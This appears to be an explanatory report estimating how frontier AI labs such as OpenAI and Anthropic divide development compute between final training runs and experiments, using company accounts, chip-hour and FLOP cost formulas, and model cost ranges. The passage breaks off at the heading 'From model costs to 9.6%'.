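# How frontier AI labs divide compute between research experiments and final training runs

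## Final training runs, experiments and the question about faster coding

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They all depend on compute, the computing power of very large fleets of specialised chips. They use some of it to run finished models for customers. The rest is development compute, which they use to build models. Analysts and company accounts usually call this research-and-development (R&D) compute.

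The final training run is the one that directly produces a released model, and it is often the largest single job a lab carries out. Before it starts, a lab does a great deal of other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing which ideas work, and training models that the company never releases. This work makes up the remainder, which is development compute minus the final training runs. The final-run share is spending on final training runs divided by spending on development compute.

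No frontier lab publishes the full split. Some of the relevant numbers come from audited company accounts, others from journalists who have seen internal documents, and the rest from analysts' estimates or guesses.

The split between experiments and final training runs matters for whether faster coding speeds up AI research. AI tools can write much of the code an experiment needs, so researchers may be able to set up more experiments than before. But each experiment still has to run on chips, so labs would need to get more chips or take them from other uses, such as final training runs.

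### Chip-hours, FLOP and dollars

Labs rent many of their chips. OpenAI owned few AI chips in 2024 and got its compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's use of computing power. The natural unit for a rented chip is the chip-hour, one chip for one hour. (Most sources write "GPU-hour", after the graphics processing units that Nvidia sells.)

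A small example shows how chip-hours convert to dollars. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.38 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $2.75 million.

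The $2 rate is a convention, and the estimated cost of the run depends on it. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand rate for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At $4.50, the same run would cost about $6.2 million. Nebius gives discounts for large reservations, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. A customer who wants a thousand chips for two months would therefore probably pay less.

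Chip-hours measure how long the hardware was occupied, while FLOP measure how much arithmetic it did. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and researchers state the size of a training run in total FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ of these operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No real job reaches that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a job achieves. Ettinger and colleagues achieved about 41% for their 32-billion-parameter model.

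With a peak speed, a utilisation and a price, anyone can turn FLOP into dollars. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation needs about 700,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 20% utilisation, the same training would take twice as many chip-hours and cost twice as much.

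Labs also use chips of different makes and generations, so analysts need a common unit to measure the size of a fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' stated specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. It also measures only capacity, so it doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

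### From an idea to a released model

Frontier labs say little about how they test whether a change to a model's architecture makes it learn faster, but developers of open models have described the process in detail. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how the company built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). SmolLM3 is far smaller than a frontier model, but the steps are probably similar.

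The idea first goes into an ablation, a test that changes one thing and holds everything else constant. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens of text. This took eight H100s about a day and a half, or just under 300 chip-hours, which costs less than $600 at $2 an hour. Some tests are much smaller. For *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the best blend of training data, researchers trained about three thousand 30-million-parameter models at 0.2 chip-hours each. *LinMix* reports that the experiments it presents used about 34,000 chip-hours in total, and that the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs, used about 51,000.

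Many ideas go no further than a small test. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be dropped, but one that helps a small model may still fail in a large one, so promising ideas need larger tests. For SmolLM3, this meant training the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number used in the final run. When the target model is too big even for that, developers test on a smaller model. Some of the ablations for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, used a model with 3 billion.

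Researchers can also train a series of models of increasing size and extrapolate the trend, which is known as a scaling law. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) recommends scaling laws as a guide for derisking expensive runs. Derisking a change means establishing that it helps, or at least does no harm, before using it in a large run. A derisking run is a smaller run that checks whether the whole plan for the final run will work. It has to come late, because changes that help separately can interact badly when a team combines them.

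At a frontier lab, some of these checks may be near-frontier experiments, which use a substantial fraction of the compute of the largest final run. A lab has enough compute for thousands of small ablations but only a handful of near-frontier experiments, so the mix of sizes matters as much as the total budget.

The final training run, as defined here, includes both pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. SmolLM3's main pre-training run used 384 chips for 30 days, or about 276,000 chip-hours, nearly a thousand times as much as a standard ablation.

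What counts as part of a final run depends partly on how the developer does its accounting. Hugging Face had to restart its run after a trillion tokens and lists the reset separately from the main run. Ettinger and colleagues include post-training in their 56 days, even though that stage included experiments with four learning rates side by side (the learning rate sets how strongly each batch of data changes the model). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explicitly says that its cost of $5.576 million covers the model's official training and excludes earlier research and ablations. That figure is therefore a final-run cost and leaves out most of the development work described above.

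After release, customers' use of the model takes inference compute, the compute needed to run a trained model. Staff and AI agents inside the lab also use inference compute when they run a model for research, and that counts as part of development.

| Step | What the chips do | Spending category |
|---|---|---|
| Small ablations | Test one change on a small model | Experiment compute, in the remainder |
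| Larger tests and derisking runs | Check that changes hold at scale and work together | Experiment compute, in the remainder |
| Synthetic data generation | Run existing models to write training material | Remainder, but not experiment compute |
| Internal use | Run models for the lab's own researchers and agents | Remainder, but not experiment compute |
| Final training run | Pre-train and post-train the model for release | Final training runs |
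| Customer use | Answer requests from outside the lab | External inference, outside development compute |

### Where faster coding meets the compute budget

For each of these tests, somebody has to modify the training code, prepare the data, launch the job and fix whatever breaks. AI coding tools can shorten that work, so a researcher who spent a week preparing one experiment might now prepare several in the same time. Hugging Face considers iteration speed the most consistent difference between successful training teams and others, because a team that runs more ablations can test more hypotheses.

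Some of the extra results may improve the algorithms, meaning the methods a lab uses to turn compute into a capable model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs comparably or worse. The paper credits several design changes in DeepSeek-V3, including a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the model works on each token. It also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. If they are roughly right, better methods can help as much as a cluster many times larger.

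The hope is that faster coding will let researchers prepare and complete more experiments, and so find better algorithms. But the additional ideas may be worse than the ones researchers would have tried anyway, or the gains may disappear at larger scale. The compute split affects how many of the prepared experiments a lab can complete. A lab that prepares twice as many experiments of the same size needs twice the experiment compute to run them.

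Even in a scenario with heavily automated research, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will still devote 35% of its compute to research experiments and only 5–10% to running the AIs that do the research.

A lab could get more compute for experiments by buying or renting more chips, taking some away from customers, or shrinking its final training runs. Headroom is the factor by which experiment compute could grow from one of these sources. The headroom from shrinking final training runs depends on how much compute they were using.

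Suppose, for simplicity, that a lab uses its 100 units of development compute only for final training runs and experiments. If final runs take 80 units, experiments get 20. Halving the final runs would free 40 units, enough for the lab to run three times as many experiments. Faster coding would be very useful to this lab, because it could move a lot of compute from final runs to experiments.

Now suppose that final runs take 10 units and experiments have 90. This case is closer to Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took roughly a tenth of OpenAI's development compute spending in 2024. Halving the final runs would free 5 units, increasing the compute for experiments by less than 6%. Cancelling them would increase it by only 11% and leave the lab with no new model to release. In reality, part of the 90 units goes to synthetic data and internal use. If experiments had only 45 units, the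 same 5 units would add 11%, which is still small compared with a doubling of prepared experiments.

Faster coding could help even without any reallocation of compute. Better code might reduce failed jobs or raise utilisation, so the same chips would complete more experiments.

How lopsided the split looks also depends on the unit. Denain and Wu measure spending, and they point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since experiments involve waiting between jobs, debugging and crashes. Say a lab spends 10% of its development budget on final runs at 40% utilisation and 90% on other work at 20%, all on identical chips at one price. The final runs then account for 10% of the dollars and 10% of the chip-hours, but about 18% of the FLOP. (The utilisation figures are invented for the example.)

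The same number of chip-hours can also cost different amounts, depending on the hourly price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from general formulas that DeepSeek-V3 should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mostly because it assumes a lower hourly price. Within a single lab, the split between final runs and experiments differs in dollars and chip-hours when the two use chips with different prices. Nebius's new list price is $9.50 an hour for a B300, a more recent Nvidia chip, and $4.50 for an H100. A lab that paid those rates and gave equal chip-hours to final runs on B300s and experiments on H100s would spend about two thirds of the money on the final runs.

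The most direct measure of how much compute a lab could reallocate is time on comparable chips, because that is what it would move from a final run to experiments. Company accounts, however, record compute in dollars.

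## Finding total development compute in company accounts

An analyst needs a lab's total spending on development compute to calculate the share used by final training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their chips, so most of that spending goes to cloud companies. However, their accounts group costs by business purpose, such as research, serving customers or sales. A research line usually includes salaries as well as compute, and compute for free users may be recorded under almost any line.

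Below, "audited" numbers come from accounts that an auditor has examined, "reported" numbers come from company filings or journalists, and "estimated" numbers are analysts' calculations.

### OpenAI's investor documents for 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors financial documents that journalists also saw. According to Epoch AI's summary of the press reports, OpenAI's compute costs that year were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and another $1 billion for research, which OpenAI had amortised over "multiple years". The figures rely on projections for the last quarter.

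Amortising a cost means spreading it across the accounts of several years. A company that spends $2 billion on research and amortises it over two years records $1 billion in the first year and $1 billion in the second. To get from the recorded $1 billion back to the actual spending, one needs to know the number of years, and the reports don't give it. Epoch AI assumes two years. It therefore counts $2 billion of research compute, adds the $3 billion for training, and arrives at $5 billion of development compute. (It groups training and research because it doesn't know how OpenAI tells them apart.)

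For a schedule of n years, the same reasoning gives:

development compute in 2024 = $3 billion + n × $1 billion

One year gives $4 billion and three years give $6 billion. The difference changes the final-run share. If final runs cost $600 million (an invented figure), they would be 15% of $4 billion, 12% of $5 billion, or 10% of $6 billion.

The formula also assumes that the whole $1 billion charge comes from research in 2024. If OpenAI amortised its 2023 research in the same way, part of the charge belongs to that earlier spending. For example, if OpenAI spent $0.5 billion on research compute in 2023 and used a two-year schedule, $0.25 billion of the 2024 charge would come from 2023 research and $0.75 billion from new research. That would imply $1.5 billion of research spending in 2024 and a total of $4.5 billion. The formula therefore gives an upper bound for any given schedule.

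Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 cloud compute spending at $6.8 billion. This equals $5 billion for development plus $1.8 billion for inference, so it probably includes the two-year assumption. From this spending, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A separate estimate, based on the electrical power OpenAI says it used, gives about 384,000. Lower spending would bring the two estimates closer together, but their uncertainty ranges already overlap, so the gap is only weak evidence that the total was below $6.8 billion.

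### OpenAI's audited accounts

Better figures became public in 2026, when Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported numbers from audited financial documents he had viewed. He says the Financial Times independently verified the numbers. OpenAI's research and development expense was $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025.

The public still knows these accounts only through a leak. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote that she was first inclined to reserve judgement on numbers she hadn't seen herself, and also thought they fitted what people already knew about the company's direction.

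The $7.81 billion for 2024 is much more than Epoch AI's $5 billion because it covers more than compute. A research and development line normally also includes data, software, and pay for researchers and engineers, often partly in shares. If compute was $5 billion, these other costs came to $2.81 billion.

The audited line helps with the amortisation problem. Provided it counts research compute in the year OpenAI used it, development compute can't have been more than $7.81 billion. A five-year schedule would imply $8 billion, which exceeds that limit. A four-year schedule would imply up to $7 billion, leaving only about $0.8 billion for staff, data and all other research costs at a company that was hiring some of the most expensive engineers in the world. Schedules of one, two or three years leave a more believable amount, so $4–6 billion is a sensible range.

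Zitron's documents also show that in 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion that counted as research and development expense. Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training models, although it presumably covered experiments and other research computing too. The payment was 55% of OpenAI's total research and development expense. The other $8.59 billion went to staff, data, other cloud companies and anything else OpenAI counted as research.

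Applying the same 55% to the 2024 figure of $7.81 billion gives $4.3 billion of development compute, near the bottom of the $4–6 billion range. This check is crude because salaries and compute may not have grown at the same rate.

### How OpenAI's compute split between development and serving

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between development and inference, after giving development a higher share in 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 cloud compute at $16.3 billion in total and its development compute at about $8 billion.

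The Microsoft payments suggest a less even split. OpenAI paid Microsoft the $10.59 billion for research and development and another $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, the accounting line for the cost of providing a product to customers. If both payments were entirely for compute, development took 64% of the spending and serving customers took 36%. The research and development payment to Microsoft alone is also about $2.6 billion more than Epoch AI's estimate of spending on development compute from all suppliers.

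OpenAI may have used its other suppliers mainly to serve customers. But its total cost of revenue in 2025, across all suppliers and including any costs other than compute, was $7.5 billion. Even if all of that was compute, and no other supplier provided compute for development, development would still have taken 59%.

An even split is possible if OpenAI recorded about $3.1 billion of the cost of serving free users outside cost of revenue. Sales and marketing, at $5.73 billion, was large enough to include this, but only $527 million of it went to Microsoft. The split could also be even if several billion dollars of the research payment to Microsoft weren't for development compute. Without evidence for either, development's share looks more likely to be about 60% than 50%.

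Development's share probably fell between 2024 and 2025, as Epoch AI says. The 2024 figures give a share of 69%, 74% or 77%, depending on whether the amortisation period was one, two or three years. All three are above the 64% from the Microsoft payments.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has disclosed more than OpenAI because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, and an amended version a week later. The October filing is a preliminary prospectus, so its contents may still change.

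According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. Its cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, up from $1.02 billion. The filing doesn't state how much of the compute went to development, but Tom's Hardware derives a minimum by subtraction:

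| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion |
| minus cost of revenue | $2.38 billion |
| minus free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion |
| leaves training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion |

The result is a minimum because Tom's Hardware treats the whole cost of revenue as compute, although part of it may have paid for other things, such as customer support. It also subtracts the most that free access could plausibly have cost. If free access had cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion.

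So at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at least $1.20 billion, or about 52%. The share probably rose, though two minimums don't prove it. For the share to have been 66% in both periods, at least $0.23 billion of the $1.02 billion cost of revenue in early 2025 would have had to be something other than compute, which seems like a lot.

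Serving became much cheaper relative to sales, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic chose research over customers. Revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, while cost of revenue grew only 2.3-fold. Anthropic also says customers wanted more compute than it had. With more chips, it would probably have spent more on serving, and the development share might then have been lower.

The filing doesn't show how much of the $5.93 billion went to final training runs, because Anthropic doesn't publish separate figures for training and research. Anthropic says it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

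The amended filing added third-quarter figures. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, so Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

Part of the jump in spending came from paying higher prices for capacity. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says that customer demand outgrew what it had. It bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Its spending therefore rose faster than its computing capacity.

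The development share from the first half may not apply to the third quarter either. If Anthropic used all of the short-term capacity to serve customers, serving took at least half of the quarter's compute spending. That is an extreme case, since Anthropic shares its chips between uses, but the purchase could have raised serving's share considerably.

### How well the earlier Anthropic estimate held up

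Before the prospectus, outside analysts had to estimate Anthropic's compute spending from leaks. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was $6.8 billion, the sum of development and inference compute. The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and Epoch took this to mean all development compute. For inference, Epoch used a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that the cost of serving customers was the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion.

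Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on "compute and infrastructure", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which is based on a draft of the prospectus. Epoch AI's estimate was about 7% too low, which may be partly because it covers only compute. Reuters also says that spending tripled from 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for that year. The Information had reported $2.5 billion.

The estimate of total expenses was much less accurate. Epoch AI estimated $9.7 billion for 2025, while the draft prospectus lists $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Epoch AI's figure came from a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which leaves out some of the costs in full accounts. The leaked compute figures were fairly accurate in this case, which slightly supports the OpenAI figures that came from similar reporting.

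Epoch AI's numbers put the development share for 2025 at 60%, which is consistent with the prospectus minimums of 52% for the first half of 2025 and 66% for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which implies about $5 billion in the second, so the annual share mostly reflects the later months.

### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is part of SpaceX, which filed a prospectus in May 2026. According to Epoch AI's documentation, SpaceX's "infrastructure and cloud computing" expense rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion under research and development and by $412 million under cost of revenue. Research and development therefore accounted for about 78% of the combined increase.

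This isn't the development share of xAI's compute. SpaceX doesn't disclose its 2024 infrastructure and cloud costs, so nobody can turn the increases into totals. Its AI business also includes the social network X, which has its own computing costs. Most of the cost of the chips appears under depreciation, which rose by $1.67 billion.

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips and pay as they use them, but SpaceX owns most of its chips. It spent about $6 billion in 2024 building Colossus, its data centre near Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI calculates that only about $300 million of this would have counted as an expense in 2024, assuming the equipment lasts six years and depreciation began in September. Looking only at expenses would therefore badly underestimate the resources that xAI had committed to AI, while counting the full $6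 billion would overestimate how much compute it used that year.

SpaceX's costs have become even harder to interpret since it began renting chips to competitors. Willison (2026) quotes the prospectus, in which SpaceX says it is training its Grok 5 model at its second Colossus site while Anthropic rents capacity across both sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, with lower fees in May and June 2026. Anthropic uses the rented chips, but their depreciation appears in SpaceX's accounts, so adding the two companies' costs together would count some chips twice.

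Google DeepMind has no separate accounts of this kind. The closest equivalent is the "Alphabet-level activities" line in its parent company's accounts, which was $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.76 billion in 2025. Alphabet says this line primarily reflects shared AI research and development, but it also includes philanthropy, legal costs and staff. It may leave out some DeepMind research that belongs to a particular product.

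Even a precise dollar figure for DeepMind would be hard to compare with OpenAI's. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin on them. Epoch AI thinks Google may pay less than half as much as a cloud customer would for the same capacity on Nvidia chips.

Capacity is not much easier to measure. Alphabet's chief financial officer said about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, but Google Cloud rents chips to outsiders and also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute at 32% to 67%, which includes compute for serving models as well as developing them.

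At Meta, the main difficulty is advertising. The company uses large AI models to choose which posts and adverts people see, and these run on the same sorts of chips as its language models. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it doesn't say how much of its AI compute goes to its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI assumes between 33% and 80% for 2025, and admits that this is rough. (MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, published clearer breakdowns when they listed their shares in January 2026.)

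The main figures are below. All of them are for a full year except the two Anthropic half-years.

| Company and period | Item | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Training compute | $3.0 billion | Reported, partly projected | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research compute, amortised | $1.0 billion | Reported, partly projected | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Inference compute | $1.8 billion | Reported, partly projected | Epoch AI |
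| OpenAI, 2024 | Development compute | $5 billion (4–6 for one to three years) | Estimated | Epoch AI; range by arithmetic |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development expense | $7.81 billion | Audited, leaked | Zitron |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and development expense | $19.18 billion | Audited, leaked | Zitron |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Of which paid to Microsoft | $10.59 billion | Audited, leaked | Zitron |
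| OpenAI, 2025 | Cost of revenue paid to Microsoft | $6.05 billion | Audited, leaked | Zitron |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Development compute | About $8 billion | Estimated | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | All compute and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | Reported, draft prospectus | Reuters |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Development compute | $4.1 billion | Estimated from press reports | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | Reported, company filing | Tom's Hardware |
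| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | Estimated | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | Reported, company filing | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Cost of revenue | $2.38 billion | Reported, company filing | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Estimated | Tom's Hardware |
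| SpaceX, 2025 | Increase in infrastructure and cloud research expense | $1.44 billion | Reported, company filing | Epoch AI |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Alphabet-level activities | $16.76 billion | Reported by the company | Epoch AI |

### Accounting traps

Comparing these figures is risky even when each one is correct. Amortisation alone changes the figure for OpenAI's 2024 development compute by up to $2 billion, and the companies also account for free users, internal use, cloud partners and staff differently.

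Free users consume inference compute without bringing in revenue, so a company may leave that compute out of cost of revenue. An analyst who subtracts only cost of revenue from total compute will then count free users' inference as development. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, this could raise the apparent development share from 66% to 73%. The effect could be larger at OpenAI, which serves around a billion people. None of the lines Zitron reported separates free users from paying ones.

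Tom's Hardware includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude in the $5.93 billion, but only some of that use is development. Using Claude to write training code counts as development, but the figure also covers uses such as a salesperson asking Claude to draft an email. The $5.93 billion is therefore a minimum for all compute that didn't serve outside users, and development compute could be a little lower.

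Sales through cloud partners make OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts look more different than the companies are. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and OpenAI didn't pay for that compute. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. But when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute, records all of the revenue and treats the partner's cut as an expense. Anthropic's compute costs therefore include serving models through partners, while OpenAI's don't.

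Including or excluding the compute used to serve a lab's models through partners can change the split substantially. Epoch AI says that Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may have required up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much serving, at the same price, to the 2025 Microsoft payments would cut OpenAI's development share from 64% to 51%. Epoch AI also estimates that partners' sales of Claude used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Removing that compute would raise Anthropic's development share from 60% to 67%. With partners excluded for both companies, the difference between OpenAI's 64% and Anthropic's 67% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

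Using the whole research and development expense as a stand-in for compute makes final runs look like a smaller share, because the expense also includes staff costs, and OpenAI pays its researchers well. The invented $600 million of final runs would be 12% of Epoch AI's $5 billion compute figure for OpenAI in 2024, but less than 8% of the $7.81 billion expense. Total expenses are even less reliable because they can include charges unrelated to compute, such as the $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme in Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026.

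Headlines about compute commitments can be similarly misleading. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute, but The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that only about $69.8 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The rest pays for capacity in later years, so it shouldn't be counted when calculating the share of current compute spending that goes to final training runs.

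Equal spending doesn't always buy equal compute. Anthropic's reported compute bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. But OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of the year, about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. That estimate comes from a competitor and may be wrong. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. If cheaper chips explain much of the gap, Anthropic could run considerably more experiments per dollar than OpenAI.

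## Estimating what the final training runs cost

Company accounts don't show what individual training runs cost, so analysts estimate them. If they know roughly how many chips a lab used and for how long, they can multiply the number of chips by the hours and the hourly price per chip. If they know more about the model than about the data centre, they can estimate how much arithmetic the training took, in FLOP, and convert that to dollars. Epoch AI used both methods to estimate OpenAI's 2024 spending.

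### Counting chips and days for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company had called it Orion internally, according to Fortune (2025), and charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for its earlier model GPT-4o. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP, so it used the first method:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

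Epoch AI gives a range for each input and estimates a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. The middle column below shows the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the low and high ends.

| | Low end | Geometric midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
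| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The lowest and highest cost estimates are less likely than the extremes of any single input, because all three inputs would have to be low together or high together. If the errors in the three inputs are independent and each input follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million.

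The chip count rests mainly on Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI studied in satellite images, checking its findings against a third party's estimate. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company couldn't get enough compute in one cluster and had to train across several. Those clusters may all have been in Goodyear, but if some were elsewhere, counting only Goodyear's chips gives too low a total.

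The dates are a little more certain. Epoch AI thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. May 1 to September 30 is 153 days, so the high end of 165 days already allows for a slightly longer run.

Other estimates are similar. A Wall Street Journal report, relayed in OODA Loop's *The next great leap in AI is behind schedule and crazy expensive*, put the computing cost of a six-month run at around $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 57,000 chips, well inside Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less, although it also uses a figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training in a worked example. These estimates probably share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

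### Converting FLOP to dollars for GPT-4o

Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It converted this to dollars with the formula introduced earlier, using standard assumptions about utilisation and price.

Suppose OpenAI used H100s at 40% utilisation, close to what the developers of Olmo 3 achieved, and paid $2 per chip-hour. Each chip would perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10¹⁸, operations per hour. The low end of the range would take 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, and the high end would take 35 million chip-hours and cost $70 million. The geometric midpoint, about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost $31 million, less than a tenth of the midpoint for GPT-4.5.

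Estimating cost from FLOP requires guessing utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run uses. Counting chip-hours doesn't, because someone who rents a chip pays for the whole hour however much of its peak speed they use. At 20% utilisation, GPT-4o's final training run would have cost between $28 million and $140 million.

The FLOP figure is often a guess as well. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI calculates some entries from parameter count and dataset size. For models whose developers disclose neither, it infers the compute from benchmark scores and labels the result low-precision. This method can overestimate compute when a lab has unusually good algorithms, because its model will score as well as one trained with more compute.

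Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a rough check. Epoch AI inferred from the model's scores that training it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $51 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost "a few $10M's" to train. This is vague, but an estimate wrong by a factor of five would probably have contradicted it.

### Which models belong to 2024

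A lab pays for a training run months before it releases the model. In what it calls a rough heuristic, Epoch AI therefore compares OpenAI's spending in 2024 with the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. The shift makes a large difference because OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 and released it in 2025. Matching by calendar year would exclude GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, and lower the final-run share to about 1%.

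Besides GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, the window contains several cheaper or less certain models:

- GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.
- Sora Turbo, which generates video. Its compute range spans a factor of 100, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which include o1 and a preview of o3. OpenAI made them by giving existing models further training with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI presumes that the existing models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and counts only the additional training, at 1% to 30% of the compute of the base model.
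- Updates of GPT-4o, such as versions that generate images or operate a computer. Epoch AI allows between 1% and 100% of GPT-4o's original compute for these.

Counting only the additional training avoids paying for the same base model twice. Denain and Wu follow the same rule.

The table below converts these ranges to dollars, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. It applies the o-series percentage to each of the five reasoning models separately and treats the updates as one group.

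| Model | Low end | Geometric midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $14 million | $31 million | $70 million |
| GPT-4o mini | $1.4 million | $4.4 million | $14 million |
| Sora Turbo | $1.4 million | $14 million | $140 million |
| o-series, five models | $0.4 million | $6 million | $72 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | $0.1 million | $3 million | $70 million |

### From model costs to 9.6%

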